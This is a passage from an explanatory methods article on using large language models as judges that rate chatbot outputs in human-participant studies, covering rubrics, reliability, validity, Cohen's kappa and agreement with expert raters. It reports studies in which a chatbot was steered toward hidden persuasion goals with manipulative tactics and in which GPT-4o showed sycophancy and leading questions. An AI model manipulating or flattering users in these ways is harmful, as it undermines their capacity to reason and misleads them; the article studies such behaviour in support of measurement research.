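# Large language models as raters of complex model outputs in studies with human participants

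## LLM judges, human raters and trained classifiers: the basic ideas

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that researchers prompt to rate or label a text according to written criteria. In studies of how people interact with AI, the text is usually what a chatbot said to a participant, and the judge rates it for qualities such as manipulation, empathy, flattery or accuracy. People or small purpose-built programs called classifiers used to do this work. Many researchers now use a judge instead, mainly because it is fast and cheap and needs no training data.

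*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how many judgments this kind of rating can require. Participants in the UK, the US and India talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health. The model had a hidden goal, such as persuading the participant to take one side of a policy dispute. In the explicit steering condition, its instructions also listed manipulative tactics to use. In the non-explicit steering condition, the instructions gave the goal but no tactics, and prohibited deception. In the policy experiment, about 2,400 people each had at least five exchanges with the model, producing roughly 12,000 replies at a minimum. Checking each of those replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises, takes almost 100,000 yes-or-no decisions.

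People can make those decisions, but they need time, pay and a rubric (social scientists call it a codebook), which contains the written definitions, scale and examples they follow. Good practice, according to *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026), also includes training the raters, collecting several ratings per item, measuring how far the raters agree, and discussing their disagreements to sharpen the definition. Human raters often disagree substantially, so one rater per reply is rarely enough, and two would double the cost.

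A trained classifier is a model, usually small, that learns from labelled examples to assign a fixed set of labels. It needs replies that people have already labelled for the exact quality being measured. Once trained, it can process thousands of replies at almost no cost. But a classifier trained to identify appeals to fear can't identify false promises, and a team that revises its definition halfway through has to relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

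An LLM judge needs a rubric and access to a model. To rate a different quality, the researcher writes a different rubric. People must still rate a subsample of the items, because judges have their own biases and researchers cannot otherwise tell whether the labels are good. Akbulut and colleagues used an LLM judge, which flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

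### How a judge produces a rating

The term "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used models such as GPT-4 to grade chatbot answers. Calling the model is easy, and researchers make most of the decisions that shape the ratings before or after that step.

A study must first define its construct, the abstract quality it wants to measure. Manipulation, for example, has many everyday meanings. Akbulut and colleagues narrowed it to influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, which separates it from persuasion by evidence. They then narrowed it further to eight cues that a reader can point to in a text. Many researchers skip this step. Desai and colleagues examined 50 measurement tasks, most of them text labelling, that researchers had given to language models in papers from leading social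 science journals. In 29 of them, the researchers referred to the concept with a single word or short phrase. In one prompt, researchers asked the model to answer 1 or 0 to whether a post was offensive, but didn't define "offensive". The rating then depends on whatever associations the model learned in training, and the researcher can't know what they are.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recorded spoken conversations about feminism between 452 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the transcripts against a rubric. The rubric covers six rhetorical techniques and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or give way to the user. It defines a leading question, for example, as one that assumes a premise and guides the participant to confirm it. Sycophancy counts as present when at least two signs from a list appear. One sign on the list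 is five or more instances of excessive validation, an explicit threshold that readers can dispute.

Small differences in a rubric change what it measures. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at three papers that compared judges with human raters on the fluency of news summaries from the same dataset. The human raters had compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges rated summaries singly or in pairs, on scales that ended at 3, 5, 10 or 100, and only one of the three papers used the original definition of fluency. A longer rubric is not always better, since Desai and colleagues cite experiments in which detailed definitions lowered a model's performance.

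The researcher then chooses the unit, the piece of text that receives one rating. Akbulut and colleagues rated each reply. Frantzi and colleagues gave the judge a whole transcript, about 1,350 words on average, and asked whether each technique occurred anywhere in it. A whole conversation gives the judge context, and some qualities exist only across messages. For example, a chatbot that drops every objection once the user pushes back looks harmless in any single message. However, almost any common behaviour will occur at least once in ten minutes of conversation, so the judge may mark it "present" in nearly every transcript.

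A judge can rate one text at a time or say which of two texts has more of the quality. Zheng and colleagues note that single ratings may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes. They also note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so 452 transcripts make 101,926 pairs. Studies with participants tend to need a score for each conversation, so that they can relate it to what that participant believed or did afterwards, and this also favours single ratings. Zheng and colleagues also describe giving the judge a correct answer to check against. In their 2023 test, this cut GPT-4's failures in grading maths answers from 14 of 20 to 3 of 20. It helps when the construct is accuracy, but not when it is empathy, which has no single correct answer.

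The prompt combines the rubric, the text to be rated and instructions for the reply. Akbulut and colleagues used a few-shot prompt, which also includes some labelled examples; a zero-shot prompt has none. The researcher also picks the model and its settings. Frantzi and colleagues chose a judge from a different company than the chatbot it was rating, to reduce the risk that the two shared quirks. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero. Their prompt required the judge to quote the passages behind each label, which lets a human check the reasoning against the transcript.

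An LLM judge returns text, which researchers have to convert into data. Frantzi and colleagues prescribed an exact format with lines such as "sycophancy: 1/0", which a short script can read. Sometimes the model refuses to answer or a content filter blocks the item. Desai and colleagues found one team that discarded such items and another that repeated the request until the model gave a number. Either choice can bias the results if the refused texts differ from the rest. In a study of manipulation they very likely would, since a filter would catch the most extreme replies. Only 4 of the 27 papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed reported how they extracted answers.

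The last step is aggregation, which turns single labels into the number that the study reports. Some teams average several runs or several judge models; Chehbouni and colleagues call the latter a jury. Akbulut and colleagues counted a reply as manipulative if the judge found at least one of eight cues. This is a natural rule, but it accumulates errors across the cues. If a judge wrongly flagged each cue in 1% of clean replies, and these errors were independent, 7.7% of clean replies would carry at least one false flag. That is close to the 8.8% that the study reports for non-explicit steering. Real errors probably cluster in the same replies, which would lower the figure. Even so, a judge that is very accurate on each cue can be much less accurate on the combined measure.

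### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings together work from political science, education and psychology on measuring things that can't be observed directly. Desai et al. and Chehbouni et al. both apply its scheme to language models. The scheme starts by distinguishing a construct from its measurement. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and a researcher can record income to measure it, but this relies on assumptions that may fail. For example, a wealthy artist with a low income has a higher status than their income suggests.

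In the simplest case, a measurement equals the true value plus an error. If the errors are random and average out to zero, as when someone measures a person's height many times with a good ruler, the mean of many measurements approaches the true value. If the ruler starts at the wrong mark, the error is systematic, and repeating the measurement does not remove it. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Errors can also depend on who is being measured. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating sites, where men and women both exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. The equivalent in an experiment is differential error, where the judge's errors differ in size or direction between conditions.

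Reliability is the degree to which ratings repeat across runs, raters or rubric wordings. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test-retest reliability, which means that a second measurement should match the first if the construct has not changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that much in a year, so something was wrong with the score. Test-retest reliability is easy to check for an LLM judge, because researchers can run it again on the same transcript. When a study uses both an LLM judge and human raters, the relevant kind of reliability is inter-rater reliability, which is agreement between different raters.

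Validity is the degree to which ratings reflect the construct they are supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence, so it is never enough to write "we validated the judge". They distinguish seven aspects of validity, of which the following three come up most for judges.

Content validity is the extent to which a measurement covers the whole construct and nothing else. In the DeepMind study, a reply that manipulates only by means outside the eight cues counts as non-manipulative. That limit may be sensible, but it means that the figure of "30.3% of replies" covers only manipulation through those cues, and this would be true even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

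Convergent validity is agreement with an established measurement of the same construct. For an LLM judge, that nearly always means agreement with human ratings, and this is by far the most common check in the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed. Agreement is weak evidence of validity if the established measurement is itself flawed. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, two criminal-risk scores that both use arrests as a proxy for crimes will agree well with each other but share the same flaw. Two judge models trained on similar text could also agree because they share a flaw.

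Ratings have predictive validity if they predict outcomes that should be related to the construct and that weren't used to make the ratings. For example, if manipulation works and the ratings measure it well, participants who saw outputs rated as more manipulative should change their minds more often. If they don't, it is hard to tell whether the ratings are poor or the theory that manipulation works is false.

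Ratings have face validity if they look plausible and hypothesis validity if they match what researchers already expect of the construct. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the ratings. Ratings have discriminant validity if they do not also measure a related quality. LLM judges have trouble with this, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which models confused criteria as distinct as fluency and relevance.

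### Measures of accuracy

Most checks on a judge produce a summary number, and the choice of number matters. Some of these numbers compare the judge's ratings with gold labels. A gold label is a single rating that the researchers treat as correct, usually after combining several human ratings. Accuracy is the share of replies on which the judge matches the gold label. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are true cases.

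A judge's precision depends on how common the feature is, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. If 300 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, it flags 270 correctly and 35 wrongly, so its precision is 89%. If only 90 are manipulative, it flags 81 correctly and about 46 wrongly, and its precision falls to 64%. The share of manipulative replies can easily differ this much between two conditions of one experiment.

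The choice of test items matters just as much. Akbulut and colleagues first tested their judge on clear positive and negative examples labeled by university experts on manipulation and influence. Accuracy was 0.948, precision 0.928 and recall 0.938. They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. This set had many borderline cases and no obvious negatives, and two people labeled each reply. Accuracy dropped to 0.573 and precision to 0.699. Neither test measured the judge's accuracy on the experiment's own replies, where easy and hard cases occur in their natural proportions.

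### Measures of agreement

Often there is no gold label, only two raters of equal standing, and then the question becomes how far they agree. The plain percentage is misleading because some agreement comes from luck. Two people who label by tossing coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed share of items on which the raters agree and Pe is the share to expect by chance. To get Pe, one assumes that each rater keeps their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but hands the labels out at random. For two labels, Pe is the product of the two "yes" rates plus the product of the two "no" rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for anything worse. Labels such as "moderate" or "substantial" for ranges of kappa are common, though Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in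 *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, warn that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

They also show how strongly kappa depends on the mix of cases. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to judge whether each dog was fit for breeding, and they agreed on 53 (88%). Nearly all the dogs were fit, so chance alone would produce 86% agreement, and kappa was only 0.18. When the authors rearranged the data so that fit and unfit dogs were about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

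A second, less well-known oddity is that, for the same level of agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters' "yes" rates are further apart. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares two cases in which raters agree on 60 of 100 items. In one, the raters say "yes" 60 and 70 times, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they say "yes" 60 and 30 times, and kappa is 0.26. A judge that flags half as many replies as the human can therefore have twice the kappa of a judge that flags about as many. A study that reports how often a chatbot manipulates needs the judge's rate to be close to the human's, so this is a good reason to publish both rates next to kappa.

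Weighted kappa suits ratings on a scale because it counts larger disagreements more heavily, so 1 against 5 counts for more than 4 against 5. The weight is commonly the distance between the two ratings or the square of that distance. Weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it estimates chance disagreement from all raters' labels pooled together. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories as well as scales, so it is useful when different crowdworkers have rated different items. On a small sample from their harder set, Akbulut and colleagues report an alpha of 0.15 between experts and the judge, and of −0.046 between experts and lay raters. They interpret this as favouring the judge. But both values are near zero, so it seems safer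 to conclude that experts agreed little with either the judge or lay raters on borderline replies.

Many papers report a correlation instead. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and it does not change if one rater adds the same amount to every score. If a human scores five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and the judge scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, although the two never gave the same reply the same score. Weighted kappa with squared distances is 0.5, and Krippendorff's alpha, treating the scores as equally spaced, is 0.4. If the offset is the same in both conditions of a study, it cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from the other, but it remains when they report a level, such as "the average reply scored 5".

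### A worked example

*The AI's Poker Face* reports statistics that seem to contradict each other. Frantzi and colleagues coded 57 transcripts by hand, used 38 to refine the judge's prompt, and kept 19 to test it. The human coder found leading questions in all 19 test conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found them in 17. The two also disagreed on two conversations for pivoting, where the chatbot dodges an argument by changing the subject, and on two for hedging, where it softens its point with cautious language.

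| Technique | Both found it | Only the human | Only the judge | Neither | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading questions | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 89.5% | 0.000 | 0.789 |
| Pivoting | 1 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 89.5% | 0.457 | 0.789 |
| Hedging | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 89.5% | 0.729 | 0.789 |

Agreement is 17 of 19 in every row. For leading questions, the human's "yes" rate is 1 and Gemini's is 17/19, so chance agreement is 1 × 17/19 + 0 × 2/19 = 17/19. This equals the observed agreement, so the numerator of kappa is 0, and so is kappa. The same happens whenever one rater uses a single label throughout and the other doesn't, however often the two agree. Kappa would still be 0 if Gemini had found leading questions in only one of the 19 conversations. If it had found them in all 19, kappa would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

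PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, replaces kappa's calculated chance level with a flat 50%, as though both labels were equally common. The formula simplifies to 2 × Po − 1, and 2 × 0.895 − 1 gives 0.789. PABAK is the percentage agreement on a different scale, so it is the same in all three rows. Kowalska and colleagues recommend it as an aid to reading kappa, not as a replacement. A large gap between PABAK and kappa suggests that one label is much more common than the other, and is a reason to look at the counts.

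Gemini, the judge, agreed with the human rater on 89.5% of the conversations for each of the three techniques, but its sensitivity and specificity varied. For hedging, it caught 13 of the 14 conversations in which the human found the technique and correctly cleared 4 of the other 5. For pivoting, it caught only 1 of 3, a sensitivity of 33%. For leading questions, its sensitivity was 17 of 19, but specificity can't be calculated because the human found leading questions in every conversation. A script that answered "yes" for every transcript would therefore have reached 100% agreement on this technique, higher than Gemini's.

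The sample of 19 conversations is also very small, so the 95% confidence interval around 17 of 19 runs from about 69% to 97%. A second human coder, also from the research team, agreed with the first that all 19 contained leading questions, so the two misses are probably the judge's mistakes and not the first coder's. The sample cannot show whether the judge would flag leading questions where there are none. More transcripts might not show this either, if GPT-4o asks at least one leading question in almost every ten-minute conversation. Rating each message separately probably would, since many messages contain no question.

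## How closely judges agree with human raters

LLM judges agree with human raters about as well as experts agree with each other on some properties, but no better than chance on others. They do best when the rating depends on something visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They do badly at picking the better of two research proposals, which experienced researchers also struggle to agree on. Much of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the differences between properties are more informative than the absolute scores.

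### Empathy in supportive conversations

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares experts, crowdworkers and LLM judges on 200 conversations in which one speaker describes a personal problem and the other offers support. The conversations come from four datasets, 50 from each, and each dataset has its own rubric. Three of the rubrics came from earlier research: Empathetic Dialogues (three questions on a five-point scale), EPITOME (three on a three-point scale) and Perceived Empathy (nine on a seven-point scale). The team wrote the fourth, Lend an Ear (six on a five-point scale). The rubrics cover 21 components of empathic communication in total, each rated on 50 conversations, so rating everything once takes 1,050 ratings.

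The experts were three of the paper's authors (two senior communication professors and a junior scholar), who worked independently. For three datasets, the crowd ratings came from the original studies. For Lend an Ear, the team recruited 150 people online. The judges were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their ratings were similar enough (a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60) that the main results use only Gemini, in a March 2025 preview version.

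The agreement measure is weighted kappa with squared distances. The median across the 21 components was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between crowdworkers and the experts. Gemini's agreement with the experts was at least 0.58 on 15 components.

This is a good result for Gemini, but it doesn't quite show that it rates as well as an expert. The 0.58 measures agreement between individual experts, whereas the 0.60 measures Gemini's agreement with the median of all three. A median of three contains less random error than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. Gemini's prompt also included three example conversations with expert scores, while the experts got only a brief overview of the rubrics. Kumar and colleagues note that communication researchers normally build a detailed rubric and practise until they agree, and that trained raters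 using a different rubric for supportive messages have reached an alpha of 0.73. They therefore regard their experts' agreement as a lower bound.

The crowdworkers did much worse, mostly by rating too high. Their average ratings were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 components. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the same response validated the speaker's emotions or demonstrated understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. In one EPITOME conversation, the supporter asked whether the other person had anyone they could reach out to. The crowdworker gave this the top score, while the experts called it a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings because it handed the work of support back to that person.

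Crowdworkers still fell short of experts when they were trained or when their ratings were averaged. The EPITOME raters had up to an hour of training with feedback, but on whether a reply explores the person's feelings, they agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. In Lend an Ear, averaging the ratings of several crowdworkers per conversation didn't bring them up to the experts' level either. So a team that wants expert-like ratings of empathy has a fairly strong case for using an LLM judge instead of crowdworkers.

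### Visible signs and inferred intentions

Agreement differs greatly between components, which the medians don't show. This selection from Kumar and colleagues shows weighted kappa for each pairing, with the median of the three expert pairs in the first column of numbers.

| Component | Experts with each other | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts | Crowd with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks questions that encourage elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
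| Explores the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Gives unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrases to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicates understanding ("interpretations") | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismisses emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows empathy (one overall question) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
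| Is fluent | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Raters can point to direct evidence of the first four components in the text, such as a question or a sentence that contains advice. But whether a reply communicates understanding depends on what the speaker meant and how the listener would take it, neither of which is in the transcript. Kumar and colleagues argue that raters then have to guess, and that their guesses differ. Across the 21 components, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67). For crowdworkers, the same correlation was only 0.17.

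One exception to this pattern is "interpretations", where Gemini agreed with the expert median far better than most pairs of experts agreed with each other. The pairwise figures suggest a reason. Two of the experts agreed well (0.62), while the third agreed little with either of them (0.26 and 0.29). The median of three ratings tends to follow the two that are close together, so Gemini could score well by agreeing with those two experts. The third expert may have had a different idea of what "understanding" means, and a high kappa with the median doesn't show that difference.

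Dismissing emotions is the more worrying exception. The experts agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.49, but Gemini reached only 0.17. Kappa tends to be low when a behaviour is rare, as the example of the dogs' eye examinations showed, but the experts rated the same 50 conversations and still agreed moderately. The estimate is rough with so few conversations. Still, dismissiveness is the kind of failure that researchers studying emotional support would most want to catch, and a team that had checked its judge only on "empathy in general" or on the median component would have missed this problem. Fluency is a different kind of exception. Rating it requires no guess about intentions, yet agreement was low for everyone, probably because nearly all the replies were easy to read and so varied little in fluency.

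High agreement on a component also doesn't mean that raters can distinguish it from similar ones. The Perceived Empathy rubric has separate components for whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. For eight of its nine components, the experts' ratings had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means that their ratings on the other components predicted more than 90% of the variation in each. The experts seem to have formed one overall impression and reported it several times. A judge that rates only this overall impression can agree with them on "validated" without distinguishing validation from acceptance.

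The choice of statistic can hide these differences. Many papers on LLM judges treat the experts' median as a gold label, split the scale into "yes" and "no", and report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Kumar and colleagues calculated F1 for every possible split. On the "accepted" component, F1 for one expert and the crowd ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100, depending only on where they split the seven-point scale. The weighted kappa between the crowd and the experts on this component was 0.18.

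### The spread across tasks

In a broader comparison, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found that the same judge can agree closely with human raters on one dataset and hardly at all on another. The researchers assembled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already rated, and prompted 11 models, mostly with the instructions given to the human raters. GPT-4o did best on average. Because it is now more than two years old, its scores are a poor guide to the level of agreement to expect today, and the variation across datasets is the more useful result.

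| What the dataset covers | Measure | GPT-4o with humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (LLMBar, ordinary items) | Cohen's kappa | 0.84 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Cohen's kappa | 0.72 |
| Toxicity in chats (ToxicChat) | Cohen's kappa | 0.49 |
| Safety of medical answers (Medical-safety) | Cohen's kappa | 0.01 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Cohen's kappa | −0.24 |
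| Reasoning in maths problems (ROSCOE-GSM8K) | Rank correlation | 0.82 |
| Quality of chatbot replies (Topical Chat) | Rank correlation | 0.26 |

GPT-4o's average agreement with human raters was 0.28 for the datasets with categories and 0.50 for those with graded scores. The second figure is Spearman's correlation, which is usually the less strict measure because it compares only the order of the items.

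Human disagreement explains some of the spread. For datasets with several ratings per item, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated a ceiling from how well a single person agrees with the group's combined rating. On DICES-990 that ceiling was only 0.27, so people hardly agreed about which conversations were unsafe. But on the yes-or-no questions in Topical Chat, GPT-4o scored 0.05 even though people agreed reasonably well, with a ceiling of 0.58.

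Refusals are another part of the explanation. Models often declined to rate sensitive items or wrote an explanation in place of a label, especially for medical safety. The team replaced each invalid answer with a random label, which pulls kappa towards zero. Random labels can't explain the scores on DICES, though, where GPT-4o's kappa was at or below −0.20 on all three versions of the dataset. A clearly negative kappa means that the judge tended to disagree with people systematically. This should concern researchers who study harmful chatbot behaviour, because their constructs are much closer to judgments of safety than to judgments of maths.

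JUDGE-BENCH and the empathy study by Kumar and colleagues appear to conflict. On graded scores, all the JUDGE-BENCH models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro in the empathy study was much closer to experts than to crowdworkers. Several differences could explain this. In the empathy study, experts and crowdworkers rated the same conversations, while JUDGE-BENCH mostly compares expert ratings of some datasets with non-expert ratings of others. Gemini was also shown examples with expert scores. And the crowdworkers' inflated ratings lower a weighted kappa but would not affect a rank correlation if everyone inflated by the same amount. The comparison on shared items is more convincing, but it covers only one construct, so it is too early to conclude that judges generally agree more with experts than with non-experts.

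Every model tested in JUDGE-BENCH also agreed with human raters more closely on human-written text than on machine-generated text. Bavaresco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models favour machine output, but the two kinds of text came from different tasks, which could also explain the gap. In all four of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, humans wrote the supportive replies. Researchers who cite their figure of 0.60 to justify using a model to judge an AI companion's replies are therefore assuming that it also holds for machine-written text, and the JUDGE-BENCH result gives some reason to doubt this.

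In JUDGE-BENCH, the standard prompt told models not to explain their answers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding examples or rewording the instructions did not consistently improve agreement with human raters. This finding may not hold for recent models, which are trained heavily to reason before they answer.

### Interpretations of interview data

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, tested whether a judge can tell good interpretations of what a speaker meant from bad ones. Five models read 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers, and each model wrote one sentence per excerpt saying what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored all 3,560 sentences. People rated 60 of them, 12 from each model, with three raters per sentence.

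The human raters ranked the models, from best to worst, as GPT-5.1, Qwen 3-32B, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Command R+. The judge ranked them as Qwen, Llama, GPT-5.1, Command R+ and Gemini. The rank correlation is 0.60, which isn't statistically significant with only five models (p = 0.28). Because the judge and the humans put the same two models at the bottom, Han and colleagues conclude that judges are better suited to screening out weak models than to replacing human judgement.

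That advice seems sensible, but this study only weakly supports it. Two random orderings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten. Gemini's sentences also often broke off in the middle, which a judge can spot without any skill at interpretation. Each model's human average comes from only 12 sentences, taken from different excerpts for different models, so some models may have had easier excerpts.

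The judge was stricter than the human raters on one excerpt and more lenient on another. In the first, a speaker reacted with "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", which a model interpreted as astonishment. The human raters gave the model's sentence 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because it added information the speaker had not explicitly stated. In the second, a speaker said little more than "for math teacher. Yeah, okay", and a model turned this into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that sentence full marks for faithfulness, while the human raters gave it 2.22.

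The judge and the humans used different rubrics. The human raters scored how well a sentence captured the intended meaning, how much nuance it preserved, and how clear it was. The judge used ready-made metrics from Amazon's Bedrock service, which define faithfulness as staying grounded in the provided text. Under that definition, marking down an inference about the speaker's feelings is defensible. The Bedrock metric for coherence was even less useful, since 59 of the 60 sentences received the top score. The study is a good reason to be wary of off-the-shelf metrics, but it doesn't show how closely Claude would have agreed with the human raters if it had used their rubric.

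### Choosing between research proposals

Expert judgement is harder for LLM judges to match when experts can't easily spell out their criteria. In an early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski et al., 2024), experts agreed with a judge's overall preferences 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Newer models have long since replaced that judge, so these figures are only of historical interest, but a 2026 test shows that the problem persists.

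*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The judge has to pick the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them. Four researchers scored each set of proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

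Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They used that researcher's preference as the gold label. They estimated human performance from the scores of the two researchers who had rated the same proposal but had not taken part in that discussion. These scores matched the gold label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, *TASTE* reports 83% agreement.

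The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the gold label on 60% of pairs, and the worst matched it on about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between roughly 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing and the other models aren't distinguishable at all. Fable 5 improved with more computation, from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. When it scored the proposals one at a time, and the higher score counted as its choice, its accuracy rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats.

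Baig and colleagues found two causes of failure. When they swapped the order of the two proposals, the probabilities that models assigned changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal. Both humans and models had instructions in the rubric not to focus on how well a proposal answered this question. But the models' written justifications suggested that this criterion drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different ones. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

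*TASTE* reports 69% accuracy for Fable 5 on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. In that case, part of its low score reflects one consistent mistake that a different prompt might prevent. A judge could make the same mistake in a chatbot study by giving credit for answering the user's question when it is supposed to rate empathy.

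The 77% is also a demanding comparison. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before any discussion, with all levels of confidence included. The benchmark contains the clear cases that remained after people had talked and the authors had discarded doubtful judgments, whereas the models judged alone. When a reader raised this in the comments on *TASTE*, one of the authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

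Weak agreement with experts also does not prove that a model has poor judgement. The gold labels record which proposal a researcher preferred, and the researcher may have been wrong about which would lead to better research. Where real outcomes exist, they are a better standard than a researcher's opinion. Studies of constructs such as empathy or manipulation rarely have a right answer to check against, which is why they rely so heavily on agreement with human raters.

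### Agreement through a shared shortcut

When a judge and a human agree, their ratings must be responding to something that they have in common. It might be the construct, or it might be a shortcut such as the length of the reply. A simple model shows why agreement can't tell these apart. Suppose that each rater's score is the sum of three unrelated parts: the construct, a shortcut that both raters use, and random error of their own. If the construct accounts for a share *c* of the variation in each rater's scores and the shortcut for a share *s*, then

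correlation between the two raters = c + s

correlation of each rater with the construct = √c

If *c* is 0.6 and *s* is 0, the raters correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.77 with the construct. If *c* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.5, they still correlate at 0.6 with each other, but at only 0.32 with the construct, and their ratings mostly measure length.

Something like this may have happened with the empathy study's component on how much effort the responder put into writing the reply. Raters can't see effort in a transcript, yet the experts agreed with each other at 0.66, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them at 0.70. Length is an obvious candidate for the shared cue, because a long reply looks like more work than a short one.

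JUDGE-BENCH includes the LLMBar dataset, which has both ordinary items and adversarial ones, where the answer that fails to follow the instruction has superficial qualities that make it look better. GPT-4o's agreement with the human labels fell from a kappa of 0.84 on the ordinary items to 0.58 on the adversarial ones. For the open model Mixtral 8x22B, it fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Good answers to ordinary items usually look good too, so a judge can score highly on those items by relying on superficial qualities.

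People can also share a bias. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, recipients of the supportive replies also rated them on six of the components. Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers' ratings matched the recipients' better than experts' did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Crowdworkers may have a better sense of what ordinary people find supportive. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both groups may instead have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their scores similar even if they viewed the replies differently.

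Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their results and recommend checking the human raters as well as the judge where shared biases are likely. Adding more raters or more items of the same kind makes the estimate of *c* + *s* more precise but doesn't separate the two. To do that, researchers have to vary the shortcut independently of the construct, for example by padding a reply with sentences that add length but no empathy and seeing whether the ratings go up.

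## What a judge should be compared with when human raters disagree

Comparing a judge with gold labels makes sense only if each item has one correct rating. Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "Your children will thank you for starting a pension today", and ten raters use a rubric to decide whether this is an appeal to guilt. Six answer yes and four answer no. Researchers would usually record "yes" and treat a judge that answers "no" as wrong. Whether that is fair to the judge depends on why the four raters answered no.

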